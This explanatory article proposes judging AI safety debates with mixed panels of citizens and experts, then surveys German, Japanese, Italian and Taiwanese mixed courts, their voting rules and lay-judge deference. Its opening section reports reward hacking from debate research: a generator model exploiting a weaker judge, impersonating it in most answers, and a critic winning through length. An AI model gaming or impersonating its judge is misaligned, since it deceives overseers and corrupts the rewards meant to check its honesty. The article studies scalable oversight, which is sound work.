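# Mixed tribunals of lay and professional judges as a model for judging AI debates

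## What is an AI debate, and why does it matter who judges it?

In an AI debate, two artificial intelligence systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or machine judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Researchers now call this problem scalable oversight.

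The problem arises from the way developers train these systems. People compare a system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what they preferred. This works as long as people can recognise a good output, even if they could not have produced it, but fails when a flaw is too subtle for them to find. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of people rating computer code when they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Such raters reward code that looks right, so the system may learn to write code that only looks right.

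Debate adds a second AI system of equal ability to find flaws in the first one's answer. The judge can then follow an exchange in which each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, rather than inspect the whole answer unaided. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter, so it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

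### One debate from question to verdict

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems answering the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The first answers Alaska and the second answers Bali. The judge at first prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which favors Alaska, until the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends at a fixed limit, or when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and the judge names a winner. Because only one debater can win, neither has a reason to let the other's false statements pass.

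A debate follows one line through the tree of all possible arguments, so the debaters in this exchange never compare the beaches or the cost of the flights. The hope is that strong debaters will steer towards the point that decides the answer. Irving and colleagues compare debate with the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate professional moves can still tell who won by counting the score at the end.

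The 2018 paper also gives the idea a mathematical form, taken from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who reads a question q and some statements and quickly returns yes or no. If one system offers an answer x with no opponent, the judge can settle questions where the test is whether some x is acceptable, written ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent may raise any objection y, the test becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that the judge accepts some answer whatever the objection. Each further round adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). If the number of rounds may grow as a polynomial in the size of the question, the same judge can in principle settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger than the class the judge could handle with a single system. The paper offers this only as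 an analogy, and the proof assumes perfect play and treats the judge as a fixed rule.

In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but experimenters usually assign the sides, so one debater has to defend an answer known to be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a pair of statements about a scientific or technological development, one true and one false. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three turns each and were told to keep each turn within 100 words. The researchers also made a second version of each debate with the arguments in the opposite order, so that the order would not favour either side. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and chose again afterwards.

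Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. In half of the runs, the consultant defends the false statement, with no opponent to point this out. Consultancy represents ordinary training on human feedback, where a person hears from only one persuasive system. The difference in results between the two procedures measures what the opponent contributes.

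### What happens to the verdict

Someone who has to make a decision can read a debate and use the verdict as advice. The verdict can also serve as a reward in training, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this use. In training, the winner receives a higher score, and the algorithm makes the winning behaviour more likely.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used such training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One model played two roles. As generator it wrote a solution, and as critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model acted as judge, reading both and voting eight times. If six votes went to the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In the comparison runs, which had no critic, the generator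 learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking, and its scores rose while its mathematics got worse. Before a third of the training was over, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic present, against 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy under debate also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice. The result also depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues warn that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently from mathematics.

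Training also extends a judge's influence well beyond the debates that the judge reads. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. A fairly small group of judges could therefore shape the answers that a very large number of people receive, and any weakness the judges share would affect those answers too. "Judge hacking" is the term for debaters learning to exploit such weaknesses. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggested that debate would extend the reasoning of a strong judge and magnify the biases of a weak one, with a threshold of ability somewhere between. Irving and Askell called this model an intuition, and there may be no sharp threshold.

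AISI has made the human judge a research subject in its own right. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the institute, argue that human judgments enter at every stage of making an AI system safe, from the selection of training data to the oversight of systems at work, and that researchers have examined the quality of those judgments remarkably little. They name five bottlenecks:

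- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- verification limited by expertise

AISI's work on debate depends directly on the quality of the judging. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would have to make to claim that debate training had produced a mostly honest system. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human verdicts, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. If that assumption fails, a system can become excellent at debate and still be dishonest.

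### Questions without an answer key

One topic in the experiment by Carro and colleagues was supersonic passenger flight. Judges had to decide whether United States policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market or only concerned exploratory research. The first answer is correct, so the researchers could count how many judges chose it before and after the debate.

Suppose instead that two AI systems debate whether a country should let supersonic airliners fly over its towns. One argues that travellers would save hours on every trip. The other replies that millions of people on the ground would have to live with sonic booms for the convenience of a few. Both may have their facts right and still disagree about how much quiet is worth compared with speed, and who should bear the burden. This is a contested-value question, meaning that its answer depends partly on values about which informed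 people disagree, so it has no answer key.

People can disagree bitterly about a claim that is simply true or false, so controversy alone does not put a question in this class. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, used disputed claims about COVID-19 and scored its judges for factual accuracy. The labelling instructions in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) separate "consensus" issues, which rest on established law, science or ethical convention, from "pluralism" issues, such as the merits of different political systems or the legitimacy of a military intervention.

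Without an answer key, nobody can score a judge's accuracy. Researchers can still measure whether judges agree with one another, or whether a judge gives the same verdict a month later, but a panel can be unanimously and consistently prejudiced. Kenton and colleagues needed the correct solutions to see that the judge was being fooled, and they point out that without such labels, practitioners cannot tell when reward hacking begins.

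In the 2018 formula, whether an answer survives every objection depends on H, the judge. If a judge who values speed replaces one who values quiet, a different answer can win, even when the debaters are perfect and nobody makes an error. This did no harm in the vacation example, because the judge was also the traveller and only had to consult her own taste. On a public question, the judge uses her own values to decide for other people. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) takes up Isaiah Berlin's view that human goods can be real and legitimate but still incompatible. If he is right, the two judges might not agree however long the argument continues.

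Research on debate has mostly avoided such cases. Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could accept debate for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph but doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may hold on to their initial moral sentiment. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety argument to research questions in AI and exclude value judgments. Yet Kenton and colleagues count "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreement to survive any amount of reflection. They suggest that an AI system facing it should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or else return the question to people for further deliberation. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify which people should deliberate.

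### Citizens, experts, or both

Organisers could draw the judges by lot from the population, often with a balance of age, sex or region. This is known as random selection, or sortition. Irving and colleagues raised a related possibility, that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be more accurate than one judge. They were particularly concerned with belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. When the question is about contested values, sortition also keeps the developer or a ministry from picking the individual judges, and it gives the people who will live with the answer a chance to help decide it. Citizens chosen this way can claim to speak for the public, which a company's staff cannot.

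Lay judges may also miss technical errors. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side might compare two aircraft in decibels as if the scale were linear, when every increase of ten decibels multiplies the power of the sound by ten. An acoustics engineer would notice at once, but a citizen drawn by lot might well not. If the opposing system then failed to explain the mistake clearly, the verdict would rest on it. Irving and Askell give a similar example from law, where deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can depend on detailed knowledge of both medicine and law.

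A panel of engineers would have the opposite weakness. Their training lets them say how loud the boom is and how far it carries, but not how many disturbed nights a faster journey justifies, and no one has given them a mandate to decide that for everyone else. The citizens' weakness corresponds to the bottleneck that Voudouris and colleagues call expertise-limited verification, and the engineers' weakness to the one they call contested values.

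It would be hard to split the work so that experts rule on the facts and citizens on the values. Irving and Askell observe that values are entangled with a large number of facts, and that developers cannot cleanly separate the two when they build a model of what people want. The supersonic debate has the same problem. Reporting the average noise over a day instead of the loudest single boom looks like a technical choice, but it already favours the airlines. Citizens would need an expert to tell them that the choice exists, and the expert would need the citizens to say which measure reflects what matters to them.

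In a mixed tribunal, lay members and professional judges hear a case together, deliberate together and each have a vote. Germany's Schöffen courts and Japan's saiban-in trials both work this way, though their numbers and voting rules differ. The proposal studied here is to judge AI debates on contested-value questions with similar panels, in which randomly selected citizens sit with subject experts such as doctors, engineers or economists. This is not an established practice, and there appears to be no published test of such a panel on AI debates. The analogy is also loose in an important way, because the professionals in a mixed court are experts in law and procedure, whereas an acoustics engineer on a debate panel would be an expert in the subject that the two AI systems dispute.

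## How do mixed courts work, and how much voting power do lay members have?

A jury in England or the United States usually consists of twelve citizens, who hear the evidence and then deliberate without the judge. The judge decides which evidence they may hear and explains the law to them. The jurors decide whether the accused is guilty and give no reasons, and in most cases the judge then chooses the sentence alone. In a mixed tribunal, the judge deliberates with the lay members, and they vote together on both guilt and the sentence. Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans (2023), in *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union*, counted 18 member states that use mixed courts in criminal cases, so mixed courts are the usual form of lay participation in Europe.

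Jurors hear the judge's account of the law in open court, where the lawyers can object to it and an appeal court can review it. On a mixed tribunal, the judge explains the law to the citizens in private, so nobody outside can check whether the explanation was fair. But the citizens can ask what a legal term means when they need it, and they can tell the judge that she has misread a witness. Austria uses both models. In its jury courts, the citizens answer a list of written questions about guilt by themselves and join the professional judges only to decide the sentence.

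German judges also prepare from a file of statements and reports that police and prosecutors collected before the trial. The presiding judge reads it, but the lay members usually do not, so they first learn about the case in the courtroom. English jurors see no file either, but they reach their verdict without anyone who has read one. In Japan, the judges and lawyers decide before the trial which issues and evidence it will cover, and the citizens join afterwards.

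### From jury courts to mixed courts in Germany

Many German states introduced juries around the revolution of 1848, when liberals wanted citizens rather than crown officials to judge political offences. Under the Courts Constitution Act of 1877, a professional judge and two lay judges (Schöffen) tried minor offences together, professional judges alone tried offences of middling seriousness, and twelve jurors decided guilt in the most serious cases.

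In January 1924, during a budget crisis, Germany's justice minister Erich Emminger abolished the jury by emergency decree. He replaced it with a tribunal in which three professional judges and six citizens deliberated together, but kept the name *Schwurgericht*, or jury court. A reform that took effect in 1975 reduced the six citizens to two. In about fifty years, the citizens' share of the votes on guilt in a murder trial therefore fell from twelve out of twelve to two out of five. The chamber that tries homicides is still called a *Schwurgericht*, but its bench is the same as that of any other grand criminal chamber, according to *Resource Material Series No. 56* from UNAFEI, a United Nations institute that trains criminal justice officials.

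### How Germany chooses its Schöffen and counts their votes

One professional judge and two lay judges (Schöffen) form the ordinary bench at a local court, which can impose up to four years in prison. The prosecution may ask for a second professional judge when a case is large. Regional courts try more serious crimes, with two or three professional judges and two lay judges.

Germany's Courts Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, provides for Schöffen to be selected in two stages. Every five years, each municipal assembly approves a list of candidates by a two-thirds vote and opens it to public inspection for a week. A committee at the local court then elects the Schöffen from these lists, also by a two-thirds vote. The committee consists of a judge, an administrative official and seven local residents chosen by elected councillors. Both bodies should make sure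 that the candidates reflect the population by sex, age, occupation and social status.

In Germany, councillors and committee members decide who may serve as a Schöffe, and the judge draws lots only to decide which days each one will sit. Local politics can therefore influence who serves, which a random draw from the electoral roll would prevent. Schöffen serve five-year terms, and the Act aims at no more than twelve ordinary sitting days a year, so a Schöffe may spend up to sixty days in court over a term. This is long enough to learn how judges discuss a case, and perhaps to pick up their habits of thought.

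During the trial, Schöffen have the same voting rights as the judges on questions of both law and fact. Section 263 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which the University of Nottingham's *Presumption of innocence* reproduces, requires two-thirds of the votes for any decision against the accused on guilt or its legal consequences. That is two votes on a bench of three, so two Schöffen who agree can convict or acquit against the professional judge.

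A conviction takes three votes on a bench of four and four votes on a bench of five, so any two members, including the two lay members, can block one. The lay members cannot secure a conviction on their own, and the professionals need at least one lay vote to convict, even when all three professionals on a five-member bench are sure of the accused's guilt.

The two-thirds rule can let a minority decide the sentence. A leaflet for lay judges from the regional court in Bremen (Landgericht Bremen) gives an example in which three members of a five-member bench want six months in prison and two want four months. Three votes are not enough for the harsher sentence, so the court adds them to the votes for the next milder one and imposes four months. If the two are the lay judges (Schöffen), their choice prevails over that of the three professional judges.

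Under section 197 of Germany's Courts Constitution Act, lay members vote before professional judges, younger ones before older ones, and the presiding judge votes last. Lay members therefore do not have to contradict a vote the presiding judge has already cast. However, if the court has appointed a rapporteur, a judge who prepares the case for the others, the rapporteur votes first. The lay members then hear the vote of a professional who knows the file especially well before they cast their own.

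The presiding judge leads the discussion before the vote, puts the questions and collects the votes, and may have made her opinion plain long before the youngest Schöffe votes. The order of voting can protect lay members from pressure at the last moment, but not from the influence of the earlier discussion. A member who is outvoted on one question must still vote on the next, so a Schöffe who voted to acquit may have to help choose the sentence.

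### Japan's bench of three judges and six citizens

Japan used juries of twelve citizens for serious offences from 1928 to 1943, according to *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials*. It brought citizens back into the courtroom in May 2009, this time on a mixed bench. The details below come from the *Act on Criminal Trials with the Participation of Saiban-in* (2004) as it stood in 2016, in the government's English translation on Japanese Law Translation.

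The Act covers crimes that carry the death penalty or life imprisonment, as well as certain intentional crimes that cause a death. Three judges sit with six saiban-in. If nobody disputes the charge, the court may use a smaller bench of one judge and four saiban-in. According to UNAFEI, however, courts use the bench of nine in almost all cases.

Chance plays a much larger part in the choice of members than it does in Germany:

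1. Each municipality draws candidates by lot from its register of voters.
2. When a case is ready, the district court draws a smaller group from those candidates and summons them.
3. The presiding judge questions them in private and excludes anyone who is ineligible or might judge unfairly. The prosecution and the accused may each reject up to four more without giving a reason.
4. The court draws the six saiban-in by lot from those who remain, and they serve until the judgment in that one case.

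The Act bars judges, prosecutors, practising lawyers, law professors and police officers from serving as saiban-in. A surgeon or an accountant may serve, because "lay" here means only having no professional connection with the law. People over seventy, students and people with pressing duties at work or at home may decline. The lay members are drawn at random, but these rules probably reduce the share of some groups, such as carers of small children, more than others.

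Saiban-in may question witnesses and the accused. Together with the judges, they find the facts, apply the law to them, and decide the sentence. The judges alone decide what the law means and how the trial should proceed. Suppose a man set fire to a house that he thought was probably empty, and a person inside died. The three judges decide whether someone who accepts a risk of death "intends" to kill, because that is a question about what the law means, and the citizens must follow their answer. All nine members of the court decide whether this man accepted that risk and is therefore guilty of murder. German Schöffen would vote on both questions.

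A conviction requires a majority of the whole bench, or five of nine votes, including at least one judge and one saiban-in, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Section 2 Saiban-in (Lay Judge) System*. This rule is much weaker than a rule of concurrent majorities, which would require both a majority of the judges and a majority of the citizens.

Sentencing works similarly. If no proposal has a majority that includes at least one citizen and one judge, the court adds the votes for the harshest sentence to those for the next milder one, and continues until it has such a majority. Suppose all six citizens want fifteen years and all three judges want ten. The citizens are a majority, but no judge is among them, so the sentence is ten years. If the judges want fifteen years and the citizens want ten, the sentence is again ten years, because three judges are not a majority.

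The Act has no counterpart to Germany's order of voting. Instead, the presiding judge must explain the relevant law carefully, keep the discussion comprehensible and give the saiban-in enough opportunity to speak. The saiban-in must state an opinion. Unlike the German rule, these duties address the discussion itself, but their success depends on how the presiding judge, who has the most authority in the room, conducts it. Members may not reveal what anyone said or how the votes were divided, so an outsider cannot easily find out whether the presiding judge did the job well.

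### Italy and Taiwan

Italy's assize courts try the most serious crimes with two professional judges and six citizens. A government bill in the Italian Senate's records already described this composition in the 1950s. The courts draw the citizens by lot from special lists. A notice from the town of Molfetta, in Apulia, invites residents aged 30 to 65 with a lower-secondary certificate to apply to the mayor to join these lists. Because people can volunteer, the draw is likely to favour those who already wanted to serve.

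Taiwan's legislature passed its Citizen Judges Act in July 2020, and the bench has the same numbers of professional and lay judges as Japan's. According to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Taiwan’s Citizen Judges Act*, the reform shifts the focus of the trial from the written judgment to the courtroom proceedings, which should narrow the knowledge gap between judges and citizens. Service is a legal duty, but only about 53% of prospective citizen judges attended, a figure reported in a Taiwanese contribution to the International Association of Judges' *The judicial practice of citizen judge system* (2023).

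| Country | Professional judges | Lay members | How the lay members join | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | A committee elects them from municipal lists | Five years |
| Japan | 3 (rarely 1) | 6 (rarely 4) | By lot from the register of voters, after screening | One case |
| Italy | 2 | 6 | By lot from lists that citizens may apply to join | One session of the court |
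| Taiwan | 3 | 6 | By lot, after screening | One case |

In Taiwan, a guilty verdict requires two-thirds of the bench, or six votes, including at least one professional judge and one citizen. The Act, as quoted in the Taipei Times (2023), also sets this threshold for a death sentence. Other sentences need five votes, again with at least one from each group. Taiwan News and Euroview, a magazine of the European Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, mention that a guilty verdict needs a professional judge's vote but not that it needs a citizen's. The omission makes no practical difference because the bench has only three judges, so six votes must include at least three citizens.

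### How often one vote decides the verdict

The same is true in Japan, where three judges need at least two citizens to reach five votes. Requiring at least one judge in the majority has only a small effect. Five or more of the nine members can vote to convict in 256 combinations. The rule excludes the seven that include no judge (six with five citizens and one with all six), which leaves 249.

A member's voting power depends on how often that member's vote can change the result. On a bench of nine, the other eight members can vote in 2⁸ = 256 ways, since each can vote to convict or acquit. The member is decisive in each combination where their vote determines whether the court convicts. Political scientists call the number of these combinations the Banzhaf measure, after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. Below, C(n, k) means the number of ways to choose k people from n.

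A citizen's vote can be decisive only when exactly four of the other eight members want to convict. There are C(8, 4) = 70 such cases. In five of them, all four are citizens, and a fifth citizen's vote would not convict because at least one judge must agree. The citizen's vote is decisive in the other 65.

A judge is decisive in all 70 of those cases, since her vote satisfies the requirement of one judge. She is also decisive when five or six citizens want to convict and both of her colleagues do not, because the citizens have a majority and need only a judge's vote. That adds C(6, 5) + C(6, 6) = 7 cases, for a total of 77.

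A judge's vote is therefore decisive in about 30% of cases and a citizen's in about 25%. Taken together, the six citizens hold 390 of the 621 decisive positions, or 63%, compared with 67% of the seats. The same method gives these results for votes on guilt on the other benches:

| Bench | Votes to convict | Each lay member is decisive in | Each professional is decisive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1 judge and 2 lay | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 cases | 2 of 4 cases |
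| Germany, 2 judges and 2 lay | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 cases | 3 of 8 cases |
| Germany, 3 judges and 2 lay | 4 of 5 | 4 of 16 cases | 4 of 16 cases |
| Taiwan, 3 judges and 6 lay | 6 of 9 | 55 of 256 cases | 57 of 256 cases |
| Japan, 3 judges and 6 lay | 5 of 9 | 65 of 256 cases | 77 of 256 cases |
| Japan, 1 judge and 4 lay | 3 of 5 | 3 of 16 cases | 11 of 16 cases |

Japan's small bench is the exception. Both benches require at least one judge to agree, but the small bench has only one judge, so the rule gives that judge a veto. The judge's vote is decisive almost four times as often as a citizen's. Anyone who copied the rule for an AI debate panel with a single subject expert would give that expert a veto, probably without meaning to.

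Germany also has a smaller exception for questions outside the two-thirds rule, such as whether the time limit for prosecution has expired. If a court of two judges and two Schöffen splits evenly on such a question, the presiding judge has the casting vote. Her vote is then decisive in six of the eight possible combinations of the other three members' votes, while each other member's vote is decisive in only two.

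These figures treat every pattern of votes as equally likely. But judges have the same training and may have worked together for years, so they probably agree more often than strangers do. Suppose that the three judges on Japan's large bench always vote together. Their joint vote is decisive whenever at least two citizens want to convict, which happens in 57 of the 64 ways the six citizens can vote. A single citizen is decisive only if the judges want to convict and exactly one of the other five citizens agrees with them, which happens in 5 of 64 cases. The citizen's power therefore falls from about 25% to about 8% under the same voting rule. The six citizens could also form a bloc, and would need only one judge to convict, but people who met for the first time at the courthouse have less reason to agree in advance.

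On the ordinary benches, the law gives a citizen's vote almost the same weight as a judge's. If the judges still decide most cases, they must gain their advantage before the vote, by agreeing among themselves, knowing the case file, settling what the law means, or persuading the citizens in a discussion that one of the judges leads.

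## Do professional judges dominate lay members in European mixed courts?

Research on European mixed courts mostly finds that lay members defer to the professional judges. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024), a review of lay participation around the world, concludes that professional judges dominate deliberation and that lay judges rarely disagree with them, citing studies from Croatia, Germany and Sweden.

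A judge can also influence lay members by being right. If she points out that a witness has changed his story, and a Schöffe changes his mind as a result, the court has worked as it should. Domination is influence that comes from status, role or control of the discussion rather than from better reasons. There is good evidence that professionals have more influence than their votes alone would give them, but it is harder to say how much of that influence is domination. Rönnau writes in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System* that German law makes it a crime to reveal what members said in deliberation. Researchers have therefore had to rely mostly on what participants tell them afterwards.

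### What judges and lay judges report

Casper and Zeisel (1972), in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts*, asked presiding judges about their experience with Schöffen (lay judges). The Schöffen rarely changed a verdict on guilt but had some influence on sentences. Casper nevertheless thought well of them, writing that they "exercise independent judgment" and bring the values and experience of the community into the court. Both findings can be true, since a person can think independently and still agree with the judge or lose the argument. The presiding judges were not neutral, though, and may not have noticed when a Schöffe disagreed but kept quiet.

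Sentencing leaves more room for lay opinions. Two people who accept the same facts can disagree about whether a burglar with three children should go to prison, and legal training does not settle their disagreement. Rönnau thinks lay judges are especially useful here because they can draw on their own social and professional experience to assess the offender. Sentencing is also the part of a criminal trial that most resembles a contested-value question.

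Two lay judges (Schöffen) can outvote the single professional on the ordinary German bench. Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, argues that they have almost no chance of doing so unless they already agree with each other when deliberation begins. A professional judge who disagrees with both Schöffen has a good chance of persuading one of them, while a Schöffe who stands alone is more likely to give in. Their votes count equally, so if professional judges succeed more often, the reason must be their official position or their arguments. Rennig's evidence is anecdotal and does not show which.

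Most of the detailed evidence comes from lay judges themselves. In *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, Machura (2016) draws on two of his own surveys. In 1996 and 1997, 151 lay judges at the local criminal court in Bochum and 417 at the one in Frankfurt completed questionnaires, and 51 of the Bochum group also gave interviews. In 2000, he surveyed 301 lay judges in administrative courts, where citizens challenge the decisions of public authorities.

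Unlike Schöffen in the criminal courts, lay judges in the administrative courts may read the case file, but three professionals can outvote them by a simple majority.

| | Local criminal courts | Administrative courts |
|---|---|---|
| Lay judges who responded | 568 | 301 |
| Usual bench | 1 professional, 2 lay | 3 professionals, 2 lay |
| Access to the case file | Usually none | Full |
| Said that some cases would have ended differently without lay judges | More than 70% | About 50% |
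| Satisfied with their role over the whole period of service | About 80% | About 80% |

Lay judges in the criminal courts reported more influence than those in the administrative courts, even though they knew less about the cases beforehand. This supports Machura's view that lay members need a clear majority to have the most influence. But the professional judges in the administrative courts had a reputation for hostility to lay participation, so the size of the bench may not explain the whole difference.

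The question covered every case a lay judge had heard, so the figure of more than 70% conflicts less than it seems to with Casper and Zeisel's finding that Schöffen rarely changed a verdict. Suppose lay members change the result in only 2% of cases. The chance that a Schöffe has seen this happen at least once is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, after fifty cases, but only about 18% after ten. More than half of the Frankfurt respondents were in their first year, so many had probably heard few cases. Either lay members changed the result in more than 2% of cases, or the respondents overestimated their influence. They had to guess what a court would have done without them, and people tend to think their own presence made a difference. Rennig had asked the same question in a study published in 1993, and concluded that people perceived the influence of Schöffen as fairly low.

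Glöckner and Landsberg ran decision-making experiments with 67 Schöffen and also asked them about their real cases. Machura reports that the Schöffen would have preferred a different opinion from the professional judges' in only 4 to 5% of cases. Most said they had contributed to the deliberations and offered dissenting opinions.

Most lay judges were also content with how the professionals treated them. In Bochum and Frankfurt, 80% rated the cooperation on their last day in court as good or very good. In the administrative courts, 71% felt the presiding judge had treated them very fairly on the last day, but only 47% said the same of the professional judges over their whole period of service.

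Lay judges' satisfaction is poor evidence against domination, because a lay judge who expects to follow the professional may be happy to do so. Machura's survey in Frankfurt measured power distance orientation, the psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for readiness to accept authority. The most deferential lay judges took part in deliberation less often than the others, but were more satisfied with their earlier work.

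Sometimes the professionals make the important decision before the lay members can discuss it. This can happen in plea deals, in which the accused usually confesses in return for a lighter sentence. Iberl and Kinzig (2023), in *Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess*, analysed almost 9,000 questionnaires about these deals from lay judges (Schöffen) in every German state. They conclude that Schöffen rarely have the influence they should have. Their university estimates that the survey reached 15% of all Schöffen in Germany (University of Tübingen, 2023). The law requires the deals to take place publicly in the main hearing, but only a fifth did.

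The Schöffen have a right to reject a deal, but that right is hard to use if the judge presents the deal as already settled. The judge can then prevail without out-arguing them or treating them with disrespect. Respondents still generally thought their office was important and would have served again. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice began overturning deal-based judgments more systematically, which Machura expected would make trial judges more careful.

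### How professionals gain their advantage

#### The case file

A presiding judge usually forms a theory of the case from the file and then tests it in court. The lay judges hear about the case in her chambers shortly before the hearing. Some presiding judges give them a neutral outline, some explain nothing, and others try to influence them. A lay judge (Schöffe) who has not seen the file may not realise that a witness has left something out, which makes it hard to ask a useful question. Lay judges seldom ask questions, though the filtering of cases and the style of some presiding judges also discourage them.

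In Machura's administrative survey, 23% of the lay judges had read the file before the hearing, 28% during it, and 10% at both times. Those who had read at least part of it were more likely to get a dissenting opinion accepted. Knowing the file probably helped, but people who take the trouble to read it may also argue harder in general.

Letting every lay judge read the case file could make them less independent. The file mainly reflects the police investigation, and the professional judge has already used it to decide that a conviction is likely enough to justify a trial. Rönnau worries that lay members who read it would become attached to the same early theory. Machura mentions experiments by Bernd Schünemann in which professional judges tended to follow the prosecutor's opinion. Lay members who know only what they heard in court might correct this error. German courts have compromised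 by letting Schöffen read the accusation and the main facts behind it, but not the whole file.

A panel judging an AI debate could avoid this problem by giving every member the same transcript, but the other advantages described below would remain.

#### The chair

Besides leading the deliberation, the presiding judge questions witnesses first and decides when others may speak. Some use these powers harshly. According to research that Machura cites, an authoritarian presiding judge silences the junior professional judges too, because their careers depend partly on the presiding judge's opinion of them. Some presiding judges even take an extra question as an insult, because it suggests they have missed something important.

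The presiding judge is especially powerful because German courts seldom take a formal vote. The members talk until they all seem to share an opinion. The presiding judge is then well placed to say what they have agreed on, and a hesitant Schöffe has to interrupt an apparent agreement to object. This process may also make her think the final decision was close to her own view all along.

On larger benches, the professionals can reach a common view before the lay members arrive. In administrative courts, they prepare the case together and hold a preliminary meeting. The lay judges would then have to redirect a discussion that has in effect already begun.

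#### The first proposal

Someone has to decide which questions the court will discuss and how to word them, and even a fair question can put some members on the defensive. If the judge asks "Is there any reason to doubt this witness?", a Schöffe (lay judge) with a vague suspicion has to defend it. If the judge instead asks "Why should we believe this witness?", those who want to convict have to give their reasons first.

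German lay judges (Schöffen) vote before the presiding judge. But when the presiding judge is the only professional on the bench, she first makes a proposal, according to Rönnau, so the Schöffen already know what she wants when they vote. This is also the type of bench on which lay members have the greatest voting power.

#### Knowledge of the law and of other cases

A study by Maira Baderschneider found that lay judges in administrative courts do not vote against the law when the professionals tell them it is clear. This is how a court should work if the law really is clear, but most lay judges cannot check that independently. Rönnau describes a widespread belief that inexperienced lay judges feel overwhelmed in complicated financial crime cases and simply accept the professionals' reasoning.

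Judges also know how courts usually decide. Research on Austrian mixed courts found that judges may cite this practice to persuade a dissenting lay member, and can add that an appeal court would decide the case differently. One Schöffe told Machura that a judge who explains how courts have decided similar cases can "decisively control and influence the decision-making".

When a presiding judge tells the Schöffen (German lay judges) what the usual sentence is, it is hard to tell whether the judge is giving them a good reason or dominating them. The usual sentence is relevant because people who commit similar crimes should receive similar sentences. But the judge can choose which earlier cases to mention, and the Schöffen may not know of any others. More experienced lay judges rely less on what the presiding judge tells them about past cases.

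#### The written judgment

The professional judge writes the judgment, and the lay judges do not sign it. If they have outvoted her, she has to explain a decision she believes is wrong. Rennig points out that she could write the reasons so badly that an appeal succeeds, and calls for research on whether outvoted judges do this. Machura lists other tricks from the German literature, such as misleading lay members about the voting rules or finding an excuse to postpone a case until different lay judges are sitting. He presents these as abuses and does not suggest that they are common.

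### Why lay members may defer without pressure

Lay members may defer even when the judge is courteous and doesn't use any of these powers. Status characteristics theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed, tries to explain why. According to the theory, people who work on a shared task quickly form expectations about who is likely to be good at it. They often base these on characteristics that society ranks, such as occupation or education, even if nobody has shown that they matter for the task.

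Members then act on their expectations by giving the high-status person more chances to speak, judging her suggestions more favourably, and giving way when she disagrees. She speaks more and wins more arguments, which seems to confirm that she was the most competent person in the group. A quiet member may have had an equally good idea, but the group never finds out. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the high-status person may not notice it.

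A professional judge has high status because her office carries prestige and her training gives her an ability that the group needs. The theory treats general prestige and specific ability as different kinds of status characteristic. It makes more sense to defer to a judge about the legal meaning of "intent", which she has studied, than about whether a nervous witness was lying, since legal training may not help much with that. An experienced German judge cited by Machura believes that Schöffen are just as qualified as professionals to understand what happened and decide the punishment, and that professionals are better only at fitting the case to the letter of the law. If he is right, lay deference about facts and sentences is a better sign of domination than deference about legal rules.

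Sanja Kutnjak Ivković applied a version of the theory to mixed courts in her work on Croatia in the 1990s. Croatian professional judges were more active in the trial than lay judges, even though their votes carried equal weight. The theory predicts this, but a judge who chairs the trial and knows the file would also ask more questions if status had no effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need courts where the professional had the same prestige but did not chair. The theory also predicts that lay members with useful expertise will gain respect, and German judges do tend to think more highly of such members.

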